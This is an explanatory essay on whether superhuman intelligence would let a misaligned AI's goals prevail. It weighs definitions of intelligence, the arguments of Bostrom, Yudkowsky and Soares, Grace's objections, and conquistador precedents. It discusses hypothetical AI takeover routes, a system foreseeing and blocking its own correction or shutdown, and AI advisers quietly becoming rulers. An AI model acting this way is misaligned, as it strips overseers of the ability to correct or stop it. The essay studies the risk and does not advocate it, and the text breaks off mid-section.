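# Does Superhuman Intelligence Make an AI System's Goals Matter More or Less?

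## What "intelligence", "power" and "goals" mean in this dispute

Superintelligence usually means an AI system that far exceeds the best human thinkers in almost all fields. Such a system's goals might differ from the ones its makers wanted, and writers on AI disagree about how much that would matter. The disagreement is largely about what intelligence does for whoever has it.

The surplus claim is that intelligence above the level of very able people adds little or no power. A superhuman system with bad goals would then be about as dangerous as a very able person with bad goals, and societies have long experience with such people. The opposing capability-gap argument is that a system far more capable than people could outmanoeuvre them and the institutions they count on to check it, so its goals would prevail, whatever they were.

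The meanings of "intelligence" and "power" are unclear, though both sides tend to use the words as if they were obvious. At least one popular definition of intelligence implies an answer to the dispute before anyone has looked at evidence.

### Four definitions of intelligence

The oldest of the four is a test score. In 1905 the French psychologist Alfred Binet gave children thirty short tasks and compared each child's result with those of others the same age. The intelligence quotient, or IQ, grew out of tests like his. It ranks a person's performance against other people's, on a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 15. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, report that such scores are stable over a person's life and predict academic performance well, which suggests they measure something real.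 But because an IQ is only a ranking, it doesn't show how much more a higher scorer can do than a lower scorer, or how much power either of them has.

Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that would also work for machines. They went through dozens of definitions by psychologists and kept what most of them shared: an individual deals with an environment, succeeds or fails at some goal there, and has to learn because the environment is partly unknown. Their summary is that "intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent here is anything that acts, whether a person or a program. They then turned the sentence into a formula:

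Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The agent is π, and μ is an environment, which can be any game, puzzle or world whose workings a computer could calculate. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, capped at 1. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces the environment, and each additional bit halves the environment's weight. The agent's intelligence is the weighted sum of its expected rewards across all such environments. This quantity is theoretical, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) warns that it is unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), however, counts the verbal version among the definitions closest to consensus.

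Taken literally, this definition settles half the dispute. If power is the ability to bring about outcomes, and intelligence is the ability to achieve goals more or less anywhere, then a more intelligent system is by definition more powerful. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, makes this connection explicit. Its *What is Intelligence?* (2013) renames intelligence "optimization power", an agent's power to shape the world according to its preferences. Anyone who adopts this usage would contradict themselves by holding the surplus claim. A sceptic would have to argue instead that no system will ever be much more intelligent than people.

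In *2023*, an essay on how he formed his views, the AI policy writer Dean Ball (2026) defines intelligence more narrowly, as the ability to extract patterns from data. The smarter of two observers finds patterns that fit the data better, or finds the same pattern sooner and from fewer examples. Ball distinguishes this ability from knowledge. He writes that Aristotle was surely more intelligent than he is, but that he would score higher than Aristotle on a biology test. On this view, a system's achievements depend on its intelligence, the data it has, and what it can do with the patterns it finds. Ball can therefore expect machines smarter than people, probably within a decade, and still think that a superintelligence determined to take over the world would fail. Those two beliefs would be very hard to reconcile under the "achieve goals anywhere" definition.

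François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of machine ability, defines intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) as the efficiency with which a system turns its built-in assumptions and experience into skill at new tasks. By this definition, a system with little intelligence can still be very skilled if its makers gave it enough practice. In a 2026 post, Chollet adds that this efficiency has an upper bound, and that improving a system near the bound is like making an already round ball rounder. Alex Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* quotes the post and mostly rejects it.

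If Chollet is right about the bound, there is a limit to how intelligent anything can be, but skill does not necessarily have the same limit. Two systems with the same ratio will end up with very different skills if one of them takes in a thousand times as much experience. The ratio is also hard to measure. Chollet's ARC-AGI benchmarks, sets of puzzles that people find easy and that resist memorization, are meant to measure it, but *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that a good result might show only an aptitude for that class of puzzle. *On the Measure of Intelligence* does not claim to have found the one true definition.

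Under the IQ, pattern-finding and conversion-ratio definitions, anyone who thinks that more intelligence brings more power has to show it. The computer scientist Ernest Davis pressed this point on the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) likens the gap between a supercomputer and people to the gap between a person and a mouse. *Superintelligence 8*, a post for a reading group on the book, quotes Davis asking whether it might be more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse. Elephants have far bigger and more complex brains than mice, but they do not run the world.

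The dispute is about facts only if the definition of "intelligence" leaves Davis's question open. One definition that does so is the ability to find patterns, reason and plan. It treats knowledge, resources and authority as separate things that may or may not accompany intelligence.

### Is the most powerful ruler the most intelligent person alive?

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) describes a challenge to the standard definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. When he gave that definition in a conversation, the other person asked whether it made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel grants the point and adds that Stalin would then be the most intelligent person who ever lived. He concludes that he had defined intelligence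 as power, whereas real power comes mostly from authority and trust.

A defender of the definition can reply that the ruler succeeds in a single environment, where he happens to hold office. In the formal version, all agents face each environment from the same starting point, and armies and treasuries belong to the environment. A fair comparison would give the ruler and a physicist the same starting position in each of many environments. Legg and Hutter also deny that success in any one case proves intelligence. They imagine a questioner who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. Whoever answers "Yes" gets the note, until the thirteenth round, when the questioner shoots anyone who says it. A dim player who has not noticed the pattern might answer "No" and live. Intelligence, on their account, means choosing the actions most likely to succeed given what one knows, so reaching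 high office does not prove it, since some people get there by luck.

The other reply, which MIRI suggests, is to divide optimization power by the resources spent, so that a dictator who needs a whole state to get his way scores lower than someone who gets the same result with a telephone. By this measure, a system that tripled its hardware and thereby doubled its effect on the world would become a third less intelligent, even though anyone worried about its goals would have more reason to worry than before.

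Both replies defend the definition against the Stalin example by excluding office and wealth from what counts as intelligence. Intelligence then no longer means power, and how much more a better reasoner would achieve from the same position becomes an empirical question. The answer may differ a good deal between a chess game and a parliament. Even a very high score on the formal measure would not settle the question, because the measure averages over every environment a computer could simulate, and the gains might all be in environments unlike ours.

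What counts as intelligence is still partly a matter of choice. The forum post *"Intelligence" vs. other capabilities and resources* lists wealth, physical strength, connections, attractiveness and charisma as things that help an agent achieve goals but that people do not normally call intelligence. Charisma is hard to separate from intelligence in an AI, because a language model has no ordinary face or voice, and any charm it has comes from the same computation as its mathematics. Patel accepts that a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Trump has, but he doubts that training a system to write code will produce them.

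### Why "an IQ of 1,000" has no clear meaning

Very large IQs appear on both sides of the argument. Ball imagines a baby who will grow up to have an IQ of 300, 500 or 1,000, and Chollet complains of people who say that future AI will have an IQ of 10,000. These numbers are harmless as shorthand for "much smarter than us", but they don't work as quantities because of how the IQ scale works.

An IQ score of 130 is two standard deviations above the mean, and about one person in 44 reaches it. Among eight billion people, the highest-ranked person would score about 195. A score of 1,000 is sixty standard deviations above the mean, and on a bell curve the odds of a person scoring that high are roughly one in 10^784, so no human population could ever supply the comparison group. A score of 200 also doesn't mean twice the intelligence of a score of 100, because 100 is only the label given to the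 average.

The scale also depends on conventions. Legg and Hutter note that some testers use a standard deviation of 25, which turns the same person's 130 into 150. IQ was originally a child's mental age divided by actual age and multiplied by 100, so a ten-year-old who performed like a twelve-year-old scored 120. By that method, a ten-year-old with an IQ of 1,000 would perform like a hundred-year-old.

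One way to give the large numbers a new meaning is to tie IQ to the computing power used to train an AI system, as the forum post *intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* does. It estimates that the human range, about 45 points either side of the mean, corresponds to close to a hundredfold difference in effective training compute. Each further 45 points would then require about ten times as much compute, and the post concludes that an IQ of 3,000 may be physically out of reach even for a civilization that used the whole energy output of its star. This is ingenious, but it replaces a rank among people with a quantity of compute, and the conversion is based on one writer's estimate. A separate problem, described in *what ai scores while we can still keep score*, is that people have so far measured AI against human performance, with school and bar exams for instance, and these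 measures stop working once the systems are ahead.

A further problem with any single number is that machine abilities may not go together the way human abilities do. IQ works for people because someone good at verbal reasoning is usually above average at spatial puzzles too. Psychologists call the common element the g-factor. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that AI systems combine superhuman performance at some tasks with mistakes that hardly any person would make, sometimes within one field. For example, an image classifier may outdo people on most pictures but mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. Language models score above the human average on IQ tests, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny that this shows a general ability to cope with the real world, or that a silly mistake shows the lack of one.

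An overall intelligence score depends on how much each task counts. One reasonable weighting might rank a system above people while another ranks it below, with no grounds for preferring either. A system that beat the best people at every task would rank above them on any weighting, so superintelligence is still a meaningful notion. But "more intelligent than people" is an unclear description of any system short of that. To judge the danger from such a system, it is more useful to ask which of its abilities are superhuman and whether those are the ones that bring power.

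### Power, goals and loss of control

Power is the ability to bring about outcomes in the world, including against opposition, whether through money, office, weapons, friends or any other means. Because it includes overcoming opposition, power is partly relative, and a system can gain it when other parties grow weaker. Bostrom also defines what he calls superpowers, such as hacking or social manipulation, relative to others. *Superintelligence 8* explains that an ability is "super" only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilization, which is much harder than being better than any one person.

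According to Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. The first has a higher-quality mind, as Einstein did compared with someone of very limited intelligence. The second amounts to a team of Einsteins, and the third is fast enough to work out general relativity within an hour. The surplus claim applies most directly to quality, so someone could accept it and still expect a great deal from numbers or speed.

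A system's goals are the outcomes its behaviour reliably steers towards, whether or not anyone intended them. A system can have goals in this sense without having feelings or wishes. A chess program has the goal of checkmate because it adapts its moves to its opponent's and keeps heading for that result. The formal measure of intelligence doesn't help predict what goals a system will have, because under that measure the tester sets the goal by deciding what to reward.

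A system is misaligned if its goals differ from what its developers or users intend. An aligned system can still have bad goals. One that faithfully helps a tyrant is aligned with its user, but most people would have cause to fear it. Ball splits alignment into three problems: whether developers can make a system hold to given values at all, what those values should be, and who gets to choose them. Misalignment as defined here belongs to the first problem, which is technical.

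Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct, stop or replace AI systems that act against their interests. The worry is as old as the field. In a lecture at Gresham College, Wilks (2019) quotes Alan Turing's 1951 suggestion that people might keep thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The definition does not require the system to be more intelligent than anyone, because people lose control whenever they can no longer use the off switch, whatever the reason.

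### Two factors

How much a system's goals matter depends on how much of the outcome the system determines and how far its goals depart from what people want. These combine more like factors in a multiplication than items in a sum, so harm requires some of both, and a given fault in the goals does more harm when the system has more influence. A program with appalling goals that can only print chess moves does little damage. A system that runs a country's electricity grid has enormous influence, but this is no cause for alarm if it steers towards exactly what the public wants.

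Superhuman intelligence could alter either factor. There are three ways in which it might make goals matter less than the capability-gap argument supposes:

- Added intelligence brings no added power. The system then determines no more of the outcome than a very able person in its place would, which is the surplus claim.
- Intelligent systems converge on good goals. A sufficiently good reasoner would work out what is worth wanting and come to want it, so the departure would shrink as intelligence grew. The orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, denies this.
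- Intelligent systems pursue no steady goal. Their actions would then pull in different directions and largely cancel out. Legg and Hutter remark that the intelligence of an agent without an objective would be "of no practical consequence".

And there are two ways in which it might make them matter more:

- The system has a greater effect. It determines more of what happens, so the same fault in its goals does more harm.
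- People have less chance to correct it. They usually put up with faulty machines because they can find the fault and repair it. A system that could foresee the repair and prevent it would keep the faulty goal, and the harm would go on adding up.

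## The argument that advanced AI would outthink people

Writers word the capability-gap argument differently, but most versions need these steps:

1. People can build AI systems whose abilities far exceed those of any person.
2. Those abilities give a system better plans, better technology and more influence over people.
3. The advantage is large enough to beat human opposition.
4. The system has goals that conflict with human ones, and it acts on them.
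5. Therefore the system's goals prevail.

The conclusion follows only if a single system meets all four conditions. A company might build a system far ahead of any mathematician without giving it the kind of advantage it would need to win a struggle for power. "Human opposition" is also ambiguous. Outwitting the cleverest person alive is much easier than defeating governments, armies and companies that act together and have their own AI tools.

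People who hold the surplus claim reject the steps about ability and advantage, but they can still agree that a system's goals might conflict with ours. Someone who accepts every step except the conflict of goals still has good reason to worry, because whoever controls a superintelligence could use it to take over. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists this risk alongside takeover by AI.

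### How Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares put it

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom observes that the fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas, and suggests that our own fate could come to depend on a machine in the same way. His main addition to this comparison is to explain how the gap could become so large. A system that is good at AI research can improve itself, and the improved version can acquire whatever skills it still lacks, such as persuasion or hacking. If this happens quickly, the system may be far ahead before any rival starts to catch up. Bostrom calls a lead large enough to allow complete domination of the world a "decisive strategic advantage".

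This account makes it easier to believe that the advantage would be large enough, but it needs an additional assumption about speed. Katja Grace, of the research project AI Impacts, disputes that assumption. As Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, points out, technology already helps to improve technology, and this has not produced an explosion. Showing that a feedback loop exists doesn't show that it is fast. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad.)

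In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and its president Nate Soares make a stronger claim than Bostrom's. They hold that loss of control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI, with consequences severe enough to threaten humanity's survival, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). The opening chapter covers whether there is a practical limit to how smart something can get, according to the book's online *Resources for Chapter 1*. A later chapter, "We'd Lose", covers how an AI inside a computer could threaten anyone and whether it would need a long time to develop a decisive technological lead, according to *Resources for Chapter 6*.

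A review on the law and security site Lawfare calls the book's central thesis unproven. One question the reviewer considers open is whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity. The surplus claim disputes the same step, and "default" is a strong word to use while that question remains open.

Other versions of the argument don't require superintelligence. Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, describes the "standard" argument as one about superintelligence and advanced technology. Karnofsky also asks what would happen if systems with human-like abilities at research and planning coordinated to overthrow humanity. He sets aside why they would want to, and concludes that people would still be in trouble. His argument relies on the number of systems and their coordination, while Bostrom's relies on superior intelligence.

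Grace describes a quick route and a slow route to the bad outcome. On the quick route, a system destroys or overpowers humanity with new technology or brilliant scheming. On the slow route, AI systems accumulate money and influence because they are better than people at getting them. The slow route requires a smaller gap in ability, but people would have years to notice it, and it works only if AI systems get to keep what they earn.

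### Better thought, faster thought and more copies

An AI system could outthink people by thinking better, thinking faster or running as many copies that share what they learn. These advantages correspond roughly to Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence.

*It's Time to Take Existential Risk from AI Seriously*, a reply to Ball's essay, gives one argument that advanced AI could think better than people. Many breakthroughs came from people who connected separate fields. Darwin arrived at natural selection after reading Malthus on population. Larry Page saw that links between web pages work like academic citations, and this became Google's ranking method. A researcher studying Gila monster venom as a treatment for diabetes started the line of work that led to Ozempic. No person can hold all published research in mind, so there are probably many more such connections that an AI able to do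 so could find.

This is plausible, but most of the advantage it describes is breadth of knowledge. A system of ordinary intelligence that had read everything might find many of the same links between fields. The examples also leave out the cross-field ideas that looked just as promising but failed, which must far outnumber those that worked. A system that proposes thousands of links still has to find out which ones are true.

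The same reply to Ball illustrates the advantage of speed and copies with a thought experiment about an alien mind in a datacenter while the rest of the world stands frozen. The mind makes thousands of copies of itself, picks the ones that do best, trains them further and repeats the process. If 10,000 copies each think ten times as fast as a person, they can do 100,000 days of human work, or about 274 years' worth, in a single day.

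The assumptions about hardware are not far-fetched. According to the reply, current models produce 50 to 100 or more tokens (pieces of words) a second, about ten to twenty times as fast as a person reads, and training a model takes so much more computing power than running it that the computers used for training could run tens of thousands of copies. For comparison, the reply cites the *AI 2027* scenario, in which 200,000 copies run at thirty times human speed, which would come to over 16,000 years of work a day. Output speed is only a rough measure of speed of thought, though, since a model may write pages of reasoning to reach something that a person sees at a glance.

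The larger problem with "274 years" is that it simply adds up everyone's hours. Ten thousand people can't write a novel in an afternoon, because chapter ten depends on chapter nine. Suppose that a fraction *s* of a project consists of steps that have to follow one another, and that the rest divides perfectly among *N* workers. If one worker would take one unit of time, the team needs *s* for the sequential part and (1 − *s*)/*N* for the rest. So the gain over a single worker is:

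gain = 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. When a tenth of the work is sequential, 10,000 copies give a gain of 9.99, and even a billion copies would give less than 10. If every step consists of thinking, the tenfold speed raises the total gain to about 100, so the system does in a day what would take one person about 100 days. The table shows how the gain changes with the sequential share.

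| Sequential share of the project | Gain from 10,000 copies | One person's work matched in a day, at ten times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 274 years |
| 0.1% | 909 | 25 years |
| 1% | 99 | 2.7 years |
| 10% | 10 | 100 days |
| 50% | 2 | 20 days |

The one-tenth figure is an illustration, and the true share varies by project. If the sequential steps involve waiting for something outside the computer, such as a crop or a court date, faster thinking doesn't shorten them either, so the day's work is worth at most ten days.

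But the same law applies to human organizations, so the correction favours people less than it may seem to. A laboratory with 10,000 researchers also gets less than a tenfold gain on a project that is one-tenth sequential. The 10,000 copies have no advantage in number over that laboratory, but they are still ten times as fast. A rival that finishes in five weeks what takes everyone else a year is hard to compete with, even if people could have come up with all of its ideas.

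Some work has almost no steps that must be done in sequence. Ten thousand copies can hold 10,000 separate conversations or search 10,000 computer networks for weaknesses, so the full multiple applies. Copies can also share what they learn in a way that people can't. A surgeon who took ten years to become good can pass on that skill only through years of teaching, while a developer who has trained one copy of a system can duplicate it and pay only to run the new copies.

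### How people came to dominate the other apes

Grace says that introductions to AI risk often start with the claim that humanity triumphed over other species because it is more intelligent. The argument then concludes that something more intelligent than humanity would triumph over us. This inference depends on what gave people their advantage over other apes. If it was the quality of individual minds, then a system with a better mind might have the same kind of advantage over us that we have over chimpanzees.

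Grace thinks this gets the history wrong. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in 21st-century America. Alice may struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's power comes from intelligence, but mostly that of the many people who lived between Alice and him and passed on what they found. He also has banks, instant messages and millions of people to trade with. Grace writes that without any of this, human-level intelligence gets a person "a piece of rope after millions of lifetimes".

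Much research on human evolution supports this view. *How Culture Makes Us Smarter* reports that a growing number of scholars think our "superpower" is cumulative culture, the ability to stockpile knowledge and hand it down. It notes that no individual could design even a kayak from scratch. The timing also fits this explanation. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *How Did Human Civilization Get Off the Ground*, people lived in small bands of hunter-gatherers for most of the last 300,000 years, and the first truly complex societies appeared only about 10,000 years ago. Individual cleverness alone does not easily explain this delay, although researchers have not agreed on what changed.

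Defenders of the intelligence explanation can answer that culture itself requires a certain kind of mind. Chimpanzees live in groups and watch each other, but they have not accumulated anything like our stock of knowledge. The relevant mental difference may be specialized, however. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich tells Harvard Magazine (2023) that human cultural capacities are "a specialized product of natural selection" and did not arise as a by-product of intelligence. On his view, genes and culture have shaped each other for more than a million years, so there may be no clean way to separate their contributions.

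Grace uses a similar point against a popular argument for rapid progress. The argument is that human and chimpanzee brains differ only slightly but their achievements differ enormously, so a small step past human level might make AI unimaginably capable. If the small difference helped our ancestors communicate, it had a huge effect because it made culture possible for the first time. AI systems can't repeat that step, because they already learn from human culture.

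The cultural explanation weakens the case for danger from a single brilliant mind, but it strengthens the case for danger from many connected ones. If people beat the other apes by pooling what they learned, then a population of AI copies that pool everything at once has more of the same advantage. A language model also starts out with a large part of what humanity has written down. Grace guesses that AI systems would "easily do better than humans" at extracting information from this material, and that they would also be better at coordinating.

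Grace makes two qualifications. First, some knowledge isn't in any text. A factory embodies its designers' work, which even its owner may not be able to write down. Second, what people get from their society depends on their position in it, on whether they have a job, a bank account and the right to own things, and people could withhold these from an AI system.

The ape precedent shows that one species can lose nearly all control over its future to another, even if nobody planned it or hated the losers. It can't show how much more power a given increase in intelligence brings, because human intelligence and culture developed together. It is also a poor guide to how fast such a shift could happen, since our ancestors took hundreds of thousands of years. The apes also had no laws, weapons or laboratories, and they did not build their rivals and could not switch them off.

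### Did Cortés and Pizarro win by cunning?

Human conquests avoid one difficulty of the ape comparison, because both sides had the same kind of brain. Kokotajlo (2020) uses three such conquests in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* to argue that a small AI could take over the world without godlike powers.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon, intending to conquer the Aztec empire. The empire had several million people, and its capital, Tenochtitlán, had over 200,000. He took the emperor hostage in the emperor's own palace and governed through him. When a Spanish governor sent a force twice the size of Cortés's to arrest him, Cortés defeated it and recruited the survivors. An uprising drove him out of the capital in 1520, but he returned the next year and took it. Francisco Pizarro arrived in Inca territory in 1532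 with 168 soldiers, during a civil war and an epidemic. He promised the emperor peace, then ambushed him and ruled through him. The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand European soldiers. By 1513 he had carried out a plan to seize strategic ports around the Indian Ocean, although in several battles his enemies had more cannon than he did.

Kokotajlo attributes the conquests to better technology combined with strategic and diplomatic cunning. He doubts that weapons alone would have been enough. If Cortés had given his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them and gone home, they would probably not have taken over Mexico. He thinks the cunning came from experience. The Portuguese had spent over a century capturing ports and building forts around Africa, and Pizarro could learn from Cortés. Kokotajlo concludes that a small force with a modest lead in technology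 and cunning can occasionally conquer large parts of the world, even when it knows little about the place and is fighting internally.

Kokotajlo warns that he is not a historian. When readers objected that he had underrated disease, he limited his claim to "times of chaos & disruption". He withdrew that limit after reading three long histories. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he again reports that his overall opinion has not changed. He can point to Afonso, who had no help from plague or civil war.

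Academic historians have a different objection. Dyck (2024) reviews eight books on the conquests in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* and says that how a small group of Spaniards defeated massive empires is a "misleading question", because the Spaniards did not fight alone. Kokotajlo's own figures support this, since he gives Cortés about 1,000 Spanish troops and between 80,000 and 200,000 allied warriors for the final assault on Tenochtitlán, which means at most one attacker in eighty was Spanish.

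In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), the historian Matthew Restall argues that native people saw the conquest as a civil war in which the Spaniards had an important but secondary part. Dyck reports that Restall now regrets even the phrase "native allies", since in many cases local leaders forged the alliance and the Spaniards joined it. Groups such as the Tlaxcalans wanted to bring down Tenochtitlán for their own reasons and found the Spaniards useful.

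Restall also rejects cunning as the explanation. An article about his book in the Indigenous news outlet ICT describes the Aztecs as accomplished diplomats who understood hardball politics, and attributes their defeat to contagious disease, political rivalries in the Valley of Mexico and Spanish steel. Historians disagree about how much weight disease and steel deserve. The books in Dyck's review mostly play them down, and one describes Incas who captured horses and made Spanish prisoners produce gunpowder. But the local alliances are central to almost every recent account.

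The political scientist J. C. Sharman is the most relevant critic on Afonso. His *Empires of the Weak* argues that Europeans had no general military superiority in this period, according to Arab News' *What We Are Reading Today*. They controlled the sea largely because the region's land-based powers took little interest in it. A scholarly review, *J.C. Sharman, Empires of the Weak*, adds that Europeans generally had to defer to Asian rulers and ally with local elites before they could set up trading posts. So Afonso seems to have gained his ports more because the great powers left him room than because he defeated those powers.

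The alliances don't make the precedent harmless. Cortés arrived with a small force, joined an existing quarrel, and ended up on the side that ruled. The Spaniards later broke their treaties with the people who had done most of the fighting. Kokotajlo sensibly concludes that an AI takeover might look like a struggle between groups of people, one of which has AI advisers that gradually become its real rulers. The conquests are evidence against the idea that a takeover requires more force than everyone else has combined.

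The conquests are weak evidence about intelligence, however. Neither Kokotajlo nor his critics suppose that the Spaniards were more intelligent than the Aztecs. Kokotajlo believes their advantage was experience, which an AI system would lack, since none has practised conquering countries. He suggests in a parenthesis that "perhaps an intelligence advantage would give it the same benefits", but the capability-gap argument has to show that it would. Pizarro's tricks worked partly because someone had already tried them on an emperor and survived, and it isn't obvious that anyone could have worked out in advance which ones would succeed.

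The cases are also somewhat selected. Kokotajlo denies that he cherry-picked, arguing that the conquistadors did not have many failures for each success. But one of the books on Dyck's list, *Death in the Snow*, is about Pedro de Alvarado, who tried and failed to win a share of Peru. The three famous victories show that a small force can win, but not how likely it is to win.

### Grace's objections to intelligence as a decisive advantage

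Grace grants that intelligence helps a system gain power, but so do money, allies, social standing and a reputation for honesty, and an AI system might have none of these. She uses two imaginary rivals, Charlotte and David, to distinguish two claims that are easily confused. The first is that if Charlotte has more control than David now, she will tend to have an even greater share later. The second is that if Charlotte is more intelligent, she will gain on David even though he starts with more of everything else. The capability-gap argument needs the second claim, and Grace knows of no good reason to believe it.

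Her evidence is that much cleverer parties often fail to take control. Like Davis, she points out that elephants don't rule gnats, and she adds that the high-IQ society Mensa isn't a major force in the world. The animal comparison is weak, because elephants and gnats hardly compete for anything and neither makes plans against the other. The Mensa comparison is more serious, though it covers only the range of human ability.

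The best reply to Grace is that a clever system could use its intelligence to get the other advantages, by earning money and persuading people to become its allies. Even in the world Grace describes, where her objection holds, this danger remains. AI systems there have no property and no vote, and people treat them with suspicion, but they are very persuasive, so there is "a constant risk of people willingly handing them power". Her objection therefore depends on how easily a system can turn intelligence into money and trust, and on whether people can stop it from doing so.

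Grace also objects that the argument compares a single AI with a single person when it should compare the AI with a society. About a hundred thousand people spent several years on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The work took that long even with the help of the mathematician John von Neumann, who was famous for his brilliance. Grace writes that anyone who expects an entity somewhat smarter than a person to produce better weapons than the project did is off by a factor of about a hundred thousand.

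Grace mentions an exception to this objection. If several mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty nine but none can solve a ten, then all of them together can't solve a ten either. The first system that can is ahead of the whole profession, although it is only slightly better than the best mathematician. So the objection is much weaker where results depend on the best single mind than where they come from the labour of many people. The other answer to the objection is that AI systems can be copied. Grace accepts that total quantity matters. She thinks AI systems that together amounted to slightly more than one von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, but systems worth a million human civilizations probably could. The argument as usually stated leaves out the factual questions of whether the total is large enough and how much of it serves the systems' own goals.

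People will also have AI tools. Grace observes that an AI agent that made pictures would have been much faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist with an image generator in late 2022. If people keep getting the abilities of AI systems as tools, the gap may never become overwhelming. If it stays small, employers may prefer people with tools, because they can't be sure what goals an AI agent has. The argument is weaker when there is little time to act. Someone deciding whether to buy a house has time to use a calculator, but a person who has to approve every step can't keep up with an opponent that acts in seconds. Grace acknowledges that agents would keep an advantage in fast-moving situations, which include some conflicts.

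Her most awkward objection for the other side concerns corporations, which can do far more than any individual and pursue goals that aren't quite the public's. Applied to corporations instead of superhuman AI, the capability-gap argument seems to show that they will take control of the future and ruin it. Corporations do cause harm, but people mostly keep them in check. Anyone who accepts the argument for AI has to explain why AI is different.

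There are plausible differences between corporations and AI systems. A corporation consists of people, who can refuse orders, leak documents or go home, while the copies of an AI system might all share the same goals. A corporation also thinks no faster than its staff. Grace anticipates such answers and replies that, if they are right, the argument should include them as premises. This seems correct. The danger would then come from systems that are much more capable than people and also don't depend on people's cooperation. A superhuman system that needed thousands of willing employees would be more like a very effective company.

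Grace still concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, though she says she doesn't see how anyone would come to think it overwhelmingly likely.

### Does an AI have to be all-powerful, or only better than people?

Ball expects an AI takeover to fail, both because of a list of practical obstacles and because any intelligence has limits. For the second reason, he borrows the scientist Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility, which is that the only way to find out what some systems will do is to run them and watch. He argues that no AI, however clever, could therefore calculate the future of a war or an economy in advance.

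*It's Time to Take Existential Risk from AI Seriously* accepts that an AI couldn't predict complex systems perfectly, but denies that this matters much. People can't predict them perfectly either, and they still reshape the world. On this view, an AI would only have to handle such systems better than people do, just as a general can win a war without foreseeing the weather by making fewer mistakes than the enemy.

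This partly answers Ball. None of the five steps at the head of this section requires a superintelligence to be omniscient, so arguing that it would not be does not refute them. The relative standard is also the right one for a contest. Grace, who is sceptical elsewhere, agrees that when the value of a performance depends on beating an opponent, a better player can still win however good the existing players are.

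But according to the reply, a superintelligence would "by definition" be able to navigate complex systems better than humanity could. This definition doesn't settle whether anyone can build one.

An advantage in reasoning is not always enough to win. A somewhat better reasoner wins only somewhat more often when chance decides most of the result, as it may in wars and elections. A small advantage can still add up over thousands of independent bets, but an attempted takeover may not allow a second try, because people who discover a failed one are likely to shut the system down. A system that starts without money, legal standing or allies also needs an advantage large enough to make up for that, while one that already manages companies and advises ministers could succeed with a much smaller one.

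## What very high IQ does for people

People who hold the surplus claim most often support it by pointing out that the cleverest people do not run the world. Grace's remark about Mensa makes this argument in one line. *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, by the computer scientists Barak and Edelman, makes it more fully, using test scores. Barak and Edelman expect AI to overtake people at software engineering, hacking and at least parts of science, but they doubt that it would be much better than people at leading a company or a country.

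### How intelligent are leaders?

Barak and Edelman argue that an AI system's main advantage over people would be the ability to process large amounts of information quickly, which IQ roughly measures in people. They reason that if this ability were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers, those with an IQ of about 145 or more. To show that leaders don't, Barak and Edelman use results from the Swedish army's entrance tests, which Dal Bó and colleagues had matched to the men's later jobs.

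| Occupation | Average score, in standard deviations above the mean | Equivalent IQ | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 113 | 1,926 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 106 | 675 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 111 | 802 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 109 | 679 |
| Doctors | 1.2 | 118 | 640 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 114 | 568 |
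| Economists | 1.0 | 115 | 530 |

The leadership jobs all pay more than any of the professions, but doctors score higher on intelligence tests than the heads of the largest firms. Barak and Edelman infer that an AI engineer would be much more useful than an AI chief executive.

Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2018), in *Are CEOs born leaders?*, find much the same in more detail. They had data on 1.3 million Swedish men born between 1951 and 1978, of whom about 26,000 ran a company between 2004 and 2010. The army had measured the men's cognitive ability and height at 18, and psychologists had interviewed them to rate their "noncognitive ability", which includes emotional stability, persistence and willingness to take responsibility. The median head of a large company (one with assets above about $1.3 billion) scored higher than 83% of men in cognitive ability (an IQ of about 114) and 92% in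 noncognitive ability, and was taller than 74%. Fewer than one in five of these executives were in the top 5% for cognitive ability.

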